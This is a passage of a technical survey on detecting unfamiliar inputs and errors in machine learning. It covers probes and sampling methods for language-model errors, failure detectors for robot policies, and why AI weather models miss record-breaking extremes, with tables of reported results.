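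Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach more favourable results by relaxing the definition of learnability. In *uniform* learning, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy is fixed in advance and is the same for all distributions. In *non-uniform* learning, the algorithm may need more examples for some distributions than for others, as long as it eventually stops. The table summarises their results. A distribution's support is roughly the region where its inputs can fall.

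| Assumption | Uniform learning | Non-uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Supports do not overlap | No | No |
| Supports are more than a known distance apart | If the familiar support has a known maximum size | Yes |
| No overlap, and one of the densities changes no faster than a known rate | If the familiar support has a known maximum size | Yes |
| No overlap, and the familiar support is convex | No | No |
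| As above, and the familiar data have a density | No | Yes |

The last two rows are for two or more dimensions. "No" means that no algorithm works for every pair that satisfies the assumption. For example, all the outside data might fall on one unknown number between 0 and 1. The rule that accepts every other number is perfect, but an algorithm can't learn from familiar examples which number to reject. This example disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a perfect rule exists and the class of rules is simple enough for ordinary classification.

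When the supports are more than a distance τ apart, the algorithm accepts everything within τ of a training example and flags the rest, so it never accepts an outside input. Suppose familiar values lie between 0 and 10 and τ is 0.5. If we divide this range into 20 intervals of length 0.5, one training example in an interval is enough for the algorithm to accept every value in it. With 1,000 examples, the algorithm wrongly flags fewer than 1% of familiar inputs on average, whatever their distribution. If each input has ten such values instead of one, the same argument requires about 10^18 cells. Real data may fall in only a few of them, but a guarantee that holds for every distribution must account for them all.

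A known limit on how fast a density can change has a similar effect. If the outside density is zero at a familiar example and cannot rise abruptly, little outside data can lie nearby. Some near OOD data is therefore learnable too. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real datasets may have such properties, which would explain why detectors often work in practice, but they leave open whether this is the actual reason.

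Restricting the shape of the familiar region also makes the problem easier. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) builds on an older result about learning from examples of one kind. The learner accepts only inputs that every rule consistent with the examples would accept. If the familiar region is known to be an interval, for instance, the learner accepts the smallest interval that contains all the examples. With 999 examples, it wrongly rejects at most 0.2% of familiar inputs on average and never accepts one from outside the region.

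Training on familiar examples alone fails for a problem that is easy with both kinds of example. Suppose a straight line separates familiar points from outside points on a flat surface. A modest number of labelled points from both sides is enough to learn the line approximately. But if the familiar points all lie on a circle, a line could separate any unseen point on the circle from the rest. That point could be familiar, or it could be where all the outside data fall. No number of familiar examples fixed in advance is enough to tell which, but a single outside example would be.

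## Trained detectors compared with likelihood and disagreement in language models and robots

Trained detectors depend on examples that resemble the inputs they will receive in use. This is hard to ensure for language models and robots, because people keep giving them new questions and tasks. Their outputs are also more complicated than a class label. A language model's wrong answer may be a paragraph of fluent text, and a robot may make hundreds of small movements before anyone can see that it has failed.

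### Two earlier studies of text

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied a network that finds the answer to a question in a given passage. They trained it on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Half of each test set came from SQuAD and half from one of five other collections, which included news and trivia questions. The network correctly answered 81% of SQuAD questions and 40% to 50% of those in most of the other collections. A detector that rejected every question from outside SQuAD would have discarded many correct answers.

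Their detector was a random forest, a set of decision trees whose votes are combined. Its seven inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the network's five highest probabilities. It was trained on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from an outside collection, each labelled by whether the network had answered correctly. The test always used a different outside collection.

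The researchers also ran the network 30 times on each question with Monte Carlo dropout, which imitates an ensemble by switching off random units in each run. The table shows the share of questions the network could answer at a given accuracy with each method.

| Score | Answer rate at 80% accuracy | Answer rate at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Variance over dropout runs | 24.5% | 15.4% |
| Highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
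| Random forest, trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Random forest, trained on SQuAD and outside questions | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Average probability over dropout runs | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Random forest using dropout results | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

With 8,000 test questions and a required accuracy of 80%, using the random forest trained on both sources let the model answer about 630 more questions than using its highest probability. Averaging the dropout runs did slightly better still and needed no labelled errors, but it took 30 times as much computation as a single run.

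The variance of the same runs was the worst score in the table, probably because runs that are all unsure can agree as closely as runs that are all confident. Disagreement was a poor score for image classifiers for the same reason.

The highest probability did badly because the same value corresponded to different accuracy in the two halves of the test. At a probability of 0.6, the network was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions but only 45% of the time on outside ones, so no single threshold suited both. When all the test questions came from SQuAD, or all came from outside, the random forest had almost no advantage. Removing passage length from its inputs lowered its answer rate from 56.1% to 51.7%. Passage lengths differ greatly between the collections, so the random forest probably learned in part to recognise where a question came from.

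The benefit also depended on which outside questions the random forest had trained on. TriviaQA and SearchQA both use snippets of web pages as passages, and training on one helped with the other. No collection helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. When examples from the test collection were available, retraining the question-answering network on them worked better than using them to train the detector.

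Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, looked for unfamiliar inputs instead of wrong answers. The usual likelihood score for generated text is *perplexity*:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t ln p(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, x))

Here x is the input, and y_1 to y_T are the words or word fragments of the output. Perplexity is low when the model gave high probabilities to its own words, so a detector flags outputs with high perplexity.

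The researchers trained a summariser on BBC articles and tested it on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Perplexity detected these with an AUROC of 0.424, worse than chance. For some CNN articles, the model's entire summary was "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like this can have a high probability whatever the article is about, which may partly explain the low score.

The trained detector was a logistic regression, a classifier with a flat boundary, applied to the average of the model's hidden features for its output. It learned to separate BBC articles from a broad collection of web pages, using 10,000 of each. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles it reached an AUROC of 0.989. Perplexity worked better on larger shifts than on smaller ones, but on Reddit stories, one of the larger shifts, it still scored 0.909 compared with the classifier's 1.000.

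The detector used web pages as a contrast to the BBC articles, and a second method does the same. It fits one Gaussian to the features of BBC articles and another to the features of web pages, then subtracts the distance to the second from the distance to the first. With features of the input, using this relative distance instead of the distance to the BBC articles alone raised the AUROC from 0.651 to 0.828.

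Both perplexity and the trained classifier failed to detect legal text as out-of-distribution for an English–French translation model. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.392, while the classifier scored 0.485 with input features and 0.507 with output features. The legal text shared 48.8% of its individual words with the training data, more than any other test set, and Ren and colleagues suggest that this similarity may have hidden the shift. These figures do not show whether the legal translations were bad, so the missed warnings may not have mattered.

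### Probes and repeated sampling

More recent work on language models has concentrated on detecting errors. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts from a model's hidden features whether an answer is wrong. A linear probe computes

P(wrong | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the list of hidden features at one layer, and w and b are numbers learned from labelled answers. It needs access to the inside of the model, but almost no extra computation.

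*Sampling-based detectors* generate several answers to the same question and measure how much they differ, which requires no labelled errors. The method resembles ensemble disagreement, except that all the answers come from one network. Neither method gives a warning when the answers share an error.

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reports that linear probes detected hallucinations much better than two sampling methods. Across three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of factual questions and statements, the probes reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000, while the sampling methods never exceeded 0.541. One sampling method measured the agreement between five answers, and the other, EigenScore, measured how widely the hidden features of ten answers were spread.

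This comparison is unfair to the sampling methods. The answers came from the benchmarks, not from the models, and each question appeared once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The probe received the features of the answer it was judging, but the sampling methods received only the question. They therefore gave both answers the same score, apart from random variation, and their AUROC would have been about 0.5 however well they predicted the models' own mistakes. Aiersilan acknowledges this mismatch and expects sampling to do better when the models write the answers themselves.

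Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, made a fairer comparison by testing how much hidden features add to the other information a detector could use. Their baseline was itself a trained classifier, which combined the text of the question and answer, the word probabilities, and the agreement between several sampled answers. They then added a probe's score and measured the change in AUROC.

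In the first task, the models had to name the catalogue number of a computer-security weakness or attack technique, and an answer counted as an error if the number did not exist. Hidden features raised the AUROC by 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. There was little room for improvement, because the catalogue number alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. The same number could appear in both the training and test data, so a classifier could partly memorise which numbers were invented.

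The second task was a set of multiple-choice questions about computer security, where the gains were 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when Li, Ma and Wang added the full text of its responses to the baseline. Hidden features therefore contained some extra information, but much less than comparing probes with a single weak baseline would suggest.

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested two models that wrote programs and then judged them. One test was to predict which programming problems each model would itself solve. Agreement between sampled programs, again measured by EigenScore, was a reasonable competitor here, unlike in Aiersilan's test, but it had no consistent advantage over methods that examined each program once.

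Language models also make errors when they use other software. In a *tool call*, a model chooses a program and supplies its inputs, such as a city and a date for a weather service. A wrong date may be in the right format, so ordinary error checks will not catch it. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect these errors. They tested 18 models and excluded those that made too many mistakes from the analysis. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.80. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.62 for models with about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 for models with 70 billion, so the probes' advantage was smaller for the largest models. The study did not compare probes with sampling.

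A detector with an AUROC above 0.80 can still raise many false alarms. When set to catch 90% of the errors, probes on the largest models also flagged about 34% of correct calls, and probes on the smaller ones flagged 50% to 60%. If 100 out of 1,000 calls are wrong, a probe on one of the largest models would catch 90 of them and flag about 306 correct calls, so more than three quarters of its alarms would be false.

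### Probes on new subjects, tasks and code

A probe may learn general signs of error or features of the particular questions on which the model did badly. Testing it on new data from the same collection does not show which it learned.

Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, tested this with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Their probes used the model's hidden features from just before it began its answer, so a warning could come before the user saw anything. They used nine sets of medical questions, from licensing exams to patient forums, and five sets of questions about a given passage.

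Moving a probe from one medical collection to another lowered its average AUROC from 0.624 to 0.558. For questions about passages, the average fell from 0.759 to 0.709. Results for individual medical pairs ranged from 0.378 to 0.808. Probes trained on all the medical collections averaged 0.500, exactly chance, when applied to questions about passages. In the other direction, the average was 0.489.

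Training on several collections recovered some of the loss. Probes trained on all but one medical collection reached an AUROC of 0.627 on the one left out, and the same approach reached 0.763 for passages. Both results are close to those of probes trained on the target collection itself. Using only 250 of the model's 2,560 hidden features, chosen by the best selection methods, raised the AUROCs to 0.689 and 0.807.

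Choosing the features carefully mattered less than using fewer of them. Random sets of 250 features reached 0.677 and 0.788. Jafar and colleagues suggest that the probe using all the features learned the topic or style of a collection instead of signs of error, which can happen with only a few thousand training examples. A language model, not a doctor, graded the medical answers, and three of the medical test sets contained no more than ten errors each. The study had no perplexity or sampling baseline, so it does not show whether an untrained score would have handled the change of subject better.

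Campos and colleagues included an untrained baseline. After writing a program, each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether the program was correct, and the probe predicted whether this verdict was right. The baseline, *verdict confidence*, was the probability the model gave to its own verdict. LiveCodeBench contains algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use existing software libraries. The table gives AUROCs. The last rows for each model are averages over changes between Python, C++ and Java.

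| Model | Test data | Probe trained on the same kind of data | Probe trained on another kind | Verdict confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | BigCodeBench | 0.639 | 0.480 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3-Coder | LiveCodeBench | 0.699 | 0.516 | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Programming languages | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.643 |
| gpt-oss | BigCodeBench | 0.507 | 0.478 | 0.598 |
| gpt-oss | LiveCodeBench | 0.829 | 0.476 | 0.544 |
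| gpt-oss | Programming languages | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.536 |

When tested on a different benchmark from the one they were trained on, the probes fell to about chance and did worse than verdict confidence in all four cases. The largest drop was for gpt-oss on LiveCodeBench, where a probe trained on the same benchmark scored 0.829 and one trained on BigCodeBench scored 0.476. Changing the programming language lowered the probes' scores less, and they still did better than verdict confidence.

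The researchers also tried to restrict a probe to the features that determine the verdict. They copied parts of the hidden features from the model's judgement of one program into its judgement of another, and looked for six directions in which this copying changed the answer. When the programming language changed, a probe on these six directions scored 0.728 for Qwen3-Coder, and the ordinary probe scored 0.668. For gpt-oss, the six-direction probe scored 0.646, slightly worse than the ordinary probe.

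Predicting whether the program itself was correct transferred better. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.656 on BigCodeBench, about the same as the model's probability of answering "yes", which scored 0.650. On LiveCodeBench, a probe trained on BigCodeBench scored 0.697, while the model's probability scored 0.815. Much of the success came from recognising hard problems. When the programming language changed and the methods had to rank different programs for the same problem, all of them scored between 0.58 and 0.64. These predictions can help a developer decide which problems need testing, but they are a weak guide to which of several programs to keep.

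The tool-call probes did better on new kinds of error. Yeats and colleagues trained probes on wrong values, missing inputs and broken syntax, then tested them on unnecessary calls, invented names and inputs of the wrong type. They also swapped the two groups, and for many models the AUROC stayed above 0.75 in both directions. Perplexity had an average AUROC between 0.61 and 0.63 for the smaller models, but 0.80 for the largest.

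The two groups of errors came from the same benchmark, though, so they shared the same tools and style of request. When the researchers trained probes for wrong values on one dataset and tested them on another, the AUROC was at best about 0.70 to 0.75. Probes trained and tested within the larger dataset had scored between 0.92 and 0.98.

### What the robot detectors use

A robot's control program is called its *policy*. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images, the robot's position and a written instruction, and output movements. They usually plan several movements at a time, carry out the first few and plan again. The detector has to warn of a failure while there is still time to stop the attempt.

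*SAFE*, introduced by Qiao Gu and colleagues in 2025, is a detector trained on the policy's hidden features from successful and failed attempts. One version, SAFE-MLP, applies a simple network to the features at each step, and another, SAFE-LSTM, uses a network with a memory of earlier steps.

Collecting failures can be expensive or dangerous, so other detectors learn only from successes. *FAIL-Detect*, by Chen Xu and colleagues (2025), includes a density score called LogpZO, which flags situations with low density under a model of successful attempts. *FIPER*, by Römer and colleagues, also needs no failures, and it raises an alarm only when two warnings coincide. The first warning comes from random network distillation, in which one network is trained to reproduce the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. It is trained only on features from successful attempts, so its errors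 tend to be larger on unfamiliar ones. The second warning comes from the entropy of the positions in several plans sampled for the same situation.

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a policy's planned movements alone contain enough information to detect failures. Its detector is trained on successes and failures but does not need access to the policy's hidden features. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) instead measures disagreement between the plans of slightly altered copies of one policy.

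| Detector | What it uses | Labelled failures |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Hidden features | Needed for training |
| FAIL-Detect | A density model of successful attempts | Not needed |
| FIPER | Hidden features and several sampled plans | Not needed |
| ActProbe | Planned movements, elapsed time and the task description | Needed for training |
| Altered copies of a policy | Planned movements of each copy | Used to choose how much to alter the copies |

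### Detecting failures from planned movements

ActProbe is based on two numbers. Suppose the policy plans H movements at a time, each consisting of D values, and plans again after s of them. Consecutive plans then overlap by H − s movements. If a_{t+i|t} is the movement for time t + i in the plan made at time t, the *temporal consistency error* is

TCE_t = (1 / ((H − s)D)) Σ_i ‖a_{t+i|t−s} − a_{t+i|t}‖²

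where the sum covers the overlap. A high value means that the policy has changed its plan. The *action chunk magnitude* is

ACM_t = √(Σ_i ‖a_{t+i|t}‖²)

where the sum covers the whole new plan. It is high when the policy plans large movements, which often come shortly before a failure.

For example, suppose a robot has one motor and plans four movements at a time. Its first plan is 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3. After two movements it makes a new plan of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1. The last two values of the first plan and the first two of the second are for the same movements, and they differ by 0 and 0.2. The temporal consistency error is the average of the squared differences, (0 + 0.04)/2, or 0.02. The magnitude of the second plan is the square root of 0.12, or about 0.35.

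A small network with about 24,000 parameters turns these two numbers into a probability of failure. It also receives the fraction of the allowed time that has passed, and its memory starts from a numerical summary of the task description. During training, every step of a failed attempt counts as a failure, including the steps before anything went wrong. In use, the detector raises an alarm when the highest probability so far exceeds a threshold set from successful attempts.

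Huang and colleagues compared the detectors on four policies in two simulated environments, LIBERO and RoboCasa. The table gives AUROCs computed from only the first quarter of each attempt. STAC-Single is an untrained score that also measures how much overlapping plans differ. It does not apply to OpenVLA, which plans one movement at a time. The trained detectors had no examples of the "new" tasks.

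| Policy and environment | Tasks | ActProbe | SAFE-MLP | SAFE-LSTM | LogpZO | STAC-Single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | Familiar | 0.801 | 0.773 | 0.782 | 0.731 | 0.653 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | Familiar | 0.763 | 0.809 | 0.757 | 0.577 | – |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | Familiar | 0.774 | 0.742 | 0.709 | 0.686 | 0.736 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa, short tasks | Familiar | 0.700 | 0.737 | 0.749 | 0.707 | 0.623 |
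| π0.5, RoboCasa, long tasks | Familiar | 0.827 | 0.747 | 0.809 | 0.738 | 0.777 |
| π0, LIBERO | New | 0.714 | 0.589 | 0.592 | 0.583 | 0.652 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | New | 0.738 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.526 | – |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | New | 0.763 | 0.615 | 0.613 | 0.655 | 0.738 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa, short tasks | New | 0.738 | 0.710 | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.660 |

On familiar tasks, ActProbe scored lower than SAFE in two of the five settings. SAFE-MLP was ahead by 0.046 with OpenVLA, and SAFE-LSTM was ahead by 0.049 on the short tasks with π0.5, where even the density score was slightly higher than ActProbe's. Averaged over all five settings, ActProbe and SAFE-MLP performed about equally well, scoring 0.773 and 0.762.

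The difference appeared on new tasks, where ActProbe averaged 0.738 and SAFE-MLP 0.648. Huang and colleagues explain that hidden features mix the appearance of a scene with the behaviour of the policy, so a detector can learn what the training tasks looked like. The result for STAC-Single supports this explanation, because it did better than SAFE-MLP on new tasks with two of the three policies to which it applied, without learning from failures. Much of ActProbe's advantage on new tasks may therefore come from its choice of inputs, with training improving it further.

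FIPER, which was also trained without examples of failure, came close to ActProbe in another test. Huang and colleagues ran their own version of FIPER with π0.5 in RoboCasa, and it scored 0.670 on familiar tasks and 0.710 on new ones, compared with 0.697 and 0.721 for ActProbe. An untrained method, which drew several plans for the same situation and measured their squared differences, scored 0.611 and 0.684.

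ActProbe also depends on the task description. The researchers trained a separate version for each of five kinds of task with GR00T, then gave each version the description of an unrelated task. For opening doors and drawers, the AUROC fell from 0.830 to 0.491, well below the 0.706 of a version with no description. An unrelated description also lowered the score for three of the other four kinds of task. A similar but incorrect description did much less harm.

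The results were weaker on a real robot. The researchers took a version trained on a simulated robot arm and used it with a humanoid robot, which had to pick up a pear or a milk carton. ActProbe was right in 11 of 24 attempts, raising an alarm during a failure or staying silent during a success. Tossing a coin would have been right in 12 on average. SAFE-MLP was right in 5 and STAC-Single in 1.

An imperfect detector can still be useful when false alarms do little harm. While training a policy by trial and error in simulation, Huang and colleagues used ActProbe to end attempts that seemed likely to fail. The policy reached the same success rate with 2.9 times fewer simulated steps.

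### Disagreement among altered copies of a policy

The poor results for disagreement in image classification and for dropout variance in question answering might suggest that it has little value as a warning. Lee and Har provide evidence against so general a conclusion. Training several large robot policies would be expensive, so they made small random changes to the weights of one. For a weight matrix W₀, copy k uses

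W_k = W₀ + (σ / √d) A_k B_kᵀ

where A_k and B_k contain random numbers, d is the number of inputs to the matrix, and σ sets the strength of the changes. A_k and B_k have only 64 columns each, so they take much less memory than a complete set of changes would. Five versions of the policy, including the original, then plan movements for the same situation. The score is the variance of their plans:

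u_t = (1/(HD)) Σ_i Σ_j Var_k[a^(k)_{t+i,j}]

where a^(k)_{t+i,j} is value j of the movement that copy k plans for time t + i. The robot carries out only the original policy's plan.

The policy in the main experiments, π0.5, starts each plan from random noise, so it can produce different plans for the same situation without any change to its weights. Lee and Har gave all five versions the same noise so that any differences came only from the weights. They compared the method with the variance of five plans made from different noise and with FIPER's two warnings (tested separately). They also tested the distance between the policy's features and the nearest cluster of features from successful attempts.

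The simulated tests covered 6,000 attempts under 12 distribution shifts, in which objects moved or changed appearance, or the surroundings changed. In the real-world test, a robot arm that had learned to put a green cup in a box was given a black one instead.

| Score | Average AUROC, 12 simulated shifts | AUROC, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Variance among altered copies | 0.866 | 0.862 |
| Entropy of sampled plans (from FIPER) | 0.843 | 0.716 |
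| Variance of sampled plans | 0.814 | 0.803 |
| Random network distillation (from FIPER) | 0.736 | 0.948 |
| Distance to clusters of features | 0.625 | 0.822 |

Disagreement among altered copies had the best average in simulation and beat the variance of sampled plans under all 12 shifts. It detected one failure in which the policy carried a bowl to where a plate had stood during training, although the plate had moved. The disagreement therefore revealed at least some errors caused by memorisation.

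The altered copies had a less consistent lead over the entropy of sampled plans, and each method did better under six of the 12 shifts. Both did badly when objects moved in one group of tasks, with AUROCs of 0.640 for the altered copies and 0.428 for the entropy. Neither Lee and Har nor Huang and colleagues tested an ensemble of separately trained policies, and Lee and Har did not test SAFE. The results show that disagreement can compete with detectors that learn only from successes, but they do not show how it compares with a detector trained on failures.

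Disagreement worked better here than in image classification, perhaps partly because a robot's plan consists of numbers. Unlike unsure classifiers, policies that are unsure where to move must still choose positions, and they may choose different ones.

The method needs no further training of the policy, but Lee and Har used labelled failures to choose σ. In simulation, they picked the value that best separated successes from failures on familiar tasks, which was 0.6 for π0.5. On the real robot, they used 20 successes and 10 failures with the green cup, and the best value was 0.1. The AUROC on the robot fell from 0.750 at σ = 0.1 to 0.400 at σ = 0.3, so a σ chosen in simulation could have made the warning worse than chance. Random network distillation, trained only on successful attempts with the green cup, gave the most reliable warnings in the 50 attempts with the black cup.

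## Rare and extreme events

The robots in these tests failed often enough for researchers to compare detectors. Other events that people want warnings about, such as the strongest hurricanes, are so rare that the training data and the tests contain few or no examples. This makes alarms less trustworthy and tests less conclusive.

### Rare cases and unfamiliar ones

More data from the original source would eventually include a tail event that belongs to the training distribution, but it might never include the inputs that a distribution shift introduces.

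Rare events and out-of-distribution events can look the same in a finite training set, because both can be absent from it. If an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a set of 500 independent examples has a 61% chance of containing none. Weather researchers use the term "gray swan" for an event that is physically possible but missing from the historical record. The same atmosphere that produced the record could produce such an event, but a predictor trained on the record has no example of it to learn from.

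A detector can raise a false alarm for a rare but legitimate case. Suppose 2% of the cat-and-dog classifier's training photographs show hairless cats, which it labels correctly. A detector required to accept 95% of familiar photographs can reject every hairless cat and still meet that requirement. Even if every hairless cat received a higher anomaly score than every OOD image, the AUROC would fall by at most 0.02.

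Haotao Wang and colleagues studied this error in *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022). They used versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet in which some classes had far fewer training images than others. Existing detectors did significantly worse than with balanced classes. They think this happened because the networks struggled to tell images of the rare classes from OOD images, so their method trains the network to separate the two.

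A detector can also miss a dangerous case that looks ordinary. A moderate tropical storm can become an extreme hurricane within days. The forecasting model's input, today's weather, is then familiar and only the outcome is extreme, so a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs is unlikely to raise an alarm.

### Many false alarms, few test cases

Suppose one case in 1,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 95% of the dangerous cases while raising false alarms for 5% of the others.

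| Out of 100,000 cases | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 harmless | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (1.9%) are right. The detector's AUROC, the usual measure of performance, is still a very good 0.99 if the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same variance. The AUROC doesn't depend on how common the dangerous cases are, so it doesn't reflect this problem. For half of the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

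Danger is still 19 times more likely after an alarm than before it. Fifty-three false alarms for each true one may be acceptable if an alarm only prompts a person to check, but not if it triggers an evacuation.

It is also hard to measure how often a detector misses rare events. If it misses each event independently with probability m, the probability of no misses in n events is (1 − m)^n. For m = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. If a detector catches all 300 events, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that its miss rate is below about 1%. For n events with no misses, this upper limit is approximately 3/n. If one case in 1,000 is such an event, collecting 300 of them takes about 300,000 cases.

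Simulation can supply more events, but a learned simulator may get their frequency wrong. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) used a simple physics-based climate model fast enough to simulate 50,000 summers. With only 400 summers, they could accurately estimate the frequency of heat waves up to about the once-in-50-years level. There is a 67% chance that 400 summers will include no once-in-a-millennium heat wave.

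The researchers also trained a neural network on 100 years of the climate model's output and ran it 50,000 times. It gave wrong frequencies even for heat waves that occur every few decades or more often. More runs reduce the effect of chance, but they don't correct errors the network has learned. Its short-range forecasts were still good enough to identify which of the climate model's simulations were heading for a heat wave. The researchers copied those simulations, stopped those less likely to produce one, and adjusted the probabilities to account for this selection. With 400 simulations at a time, they obtained accurate frequencies for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years. Developers could use a similar method to collect rare cases for testing a detector, if the physics-based model represents them well.

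### Two meanings of "ensemble"

The ensembles in earlier sections consist mostly of separately trained predictors. In weather forecasting, an ensemble is usually a set of possible futures. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the measured starting conditions grow with time. A *forecast ensemble* runs many forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, or with a model that includes some randomness. If 10 of 50 forecasts predict a storm on a coast, the estimated probability is 20%.

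The spread of a forecast ensemble shows how uncertain the future is according to the model, but not whether the model is right. A model that has never learned how storms intensify may produce 50 different forecasts, none of which contains a strong storm.

In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) built forecast ensembles from three AI models that normally give a single forecast. They made 50 versions of the starting conditions in four ways, from random noise to patterns designed to follow the fastest-growing errors. The choice of model affected the results more than the way the starting conditions were varied. These ensembles still performed worse than a physics-based ensemble and an AI model trained to produce a range of forecasts.

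### Storms stronger than any in training

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) edited a weather model's training data to make a rare event unfamiliar to it. The model, FourCastNet, is a neural network that predicts global weather six hours ahead and repeats this step to forecast further ahead. It is trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

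The researchers trained one version of FourCastNet on all the data from 1979 to 2015. For another, they removed every moment when the air pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Stronger storms have lower pressure at the centre, so this removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. A control version used an equally small dataset that kept the strong storms. The researchers trained each version five times, starting from different random weights.

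The researchers tested each version on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, which they treated as Category 5. Storms this strong were rare in the training data for the full and control versions, and the version without strong storms was trained on no tropical cyclones as strong as these.

One test case was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours in 2023. Each version had five networks, each run from 51 slightly different starting conditions, for a total of 255 forecasts per version. In almost all forecasts from the full and control versions, Lee reached Category 5, about a day late. In every forecast from the version without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and its pressure then stayed above 980 hPa for the whole five days.

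This ensemble varied both the starting conditions and the trained networks, but none of its 255 forecasts came near the real storm, so its spread gave no warning of the miss. Across all 20 storms, none of the 5,100 forecasts from this version reached the lowest observed pressures. A few fell to 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable. Sun and colleagues tested forecasts rather than a detector, so they did not measure whether the spread was larger where the errors were larger.

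Forecasts that started a day before the storm reached 988 hPa would have passed a simple check for unfamiliar inputs, because the tropical pressures were still within the range of the training data. The same check would have flagged forecasts that started a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, but only if it considered the tropics separately, because the training data still contained storms with equally low pressure at higher latitudes.

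Training on those higher-latitude storms did not enable the network to predict strong tropical ones. Higher-latitude storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones are driven by heat from condensing water vapour. Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean helped more. When the researchers removed strong storms from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the network could still partly predict Category 5 storms in that region. In the western Pacific, it did about as well as the full version on 3 of 13 storms.

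Standard tests did not reveal the weakness. The full, control and edited versions had similar accuracy for global weather and for weak tropical cyclones.

Good average results can also hide a weakness in predicting rare storm tracks. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better overall than physics-based models from 2020 to 2024, but did worse than they did on the rare typhoons that turned suddenly, such as Khanun in 2023.

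More recent AI systems forecast tropical cyclones much better. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which learned from a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data. Its track forecasts are more than a day ahead of those from the best global models, and it predicts intensity better than specialised regional models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models improved on the leading physics-based ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than globally. These systems had strong storms in their training data, so their success does not contradict Sun and colleagues' result.

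### Why testing only on extremes is misleading

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) divided the world into a grid and found every case in 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and month. Counting each grid cell and time separately, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

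The AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi were mostly more accurate over all weather than HRES, the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and the underestimate grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken.

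Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, found a similar pattern in ten AI models during two heat waves and two cold spells. In forecasts made five days ahead, the underestimate grew by 0.34 to 0.56 standard deviations for each further standard deviation of cold. For heat, it grew by at most about 0.28, and by close to zero for one model.

Even the best possible single forecast would show some underestimation of this kind. GraphCast and similar models are trained to give a single forecast close to the average of the possible futures. Suppose the day's temperature differs from normal by the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part, which are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 degrees. The best single forecast of that difference is the predictable part.

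| Days selected | Average forecast | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome 6 degrees above normal | 3 | 6 |
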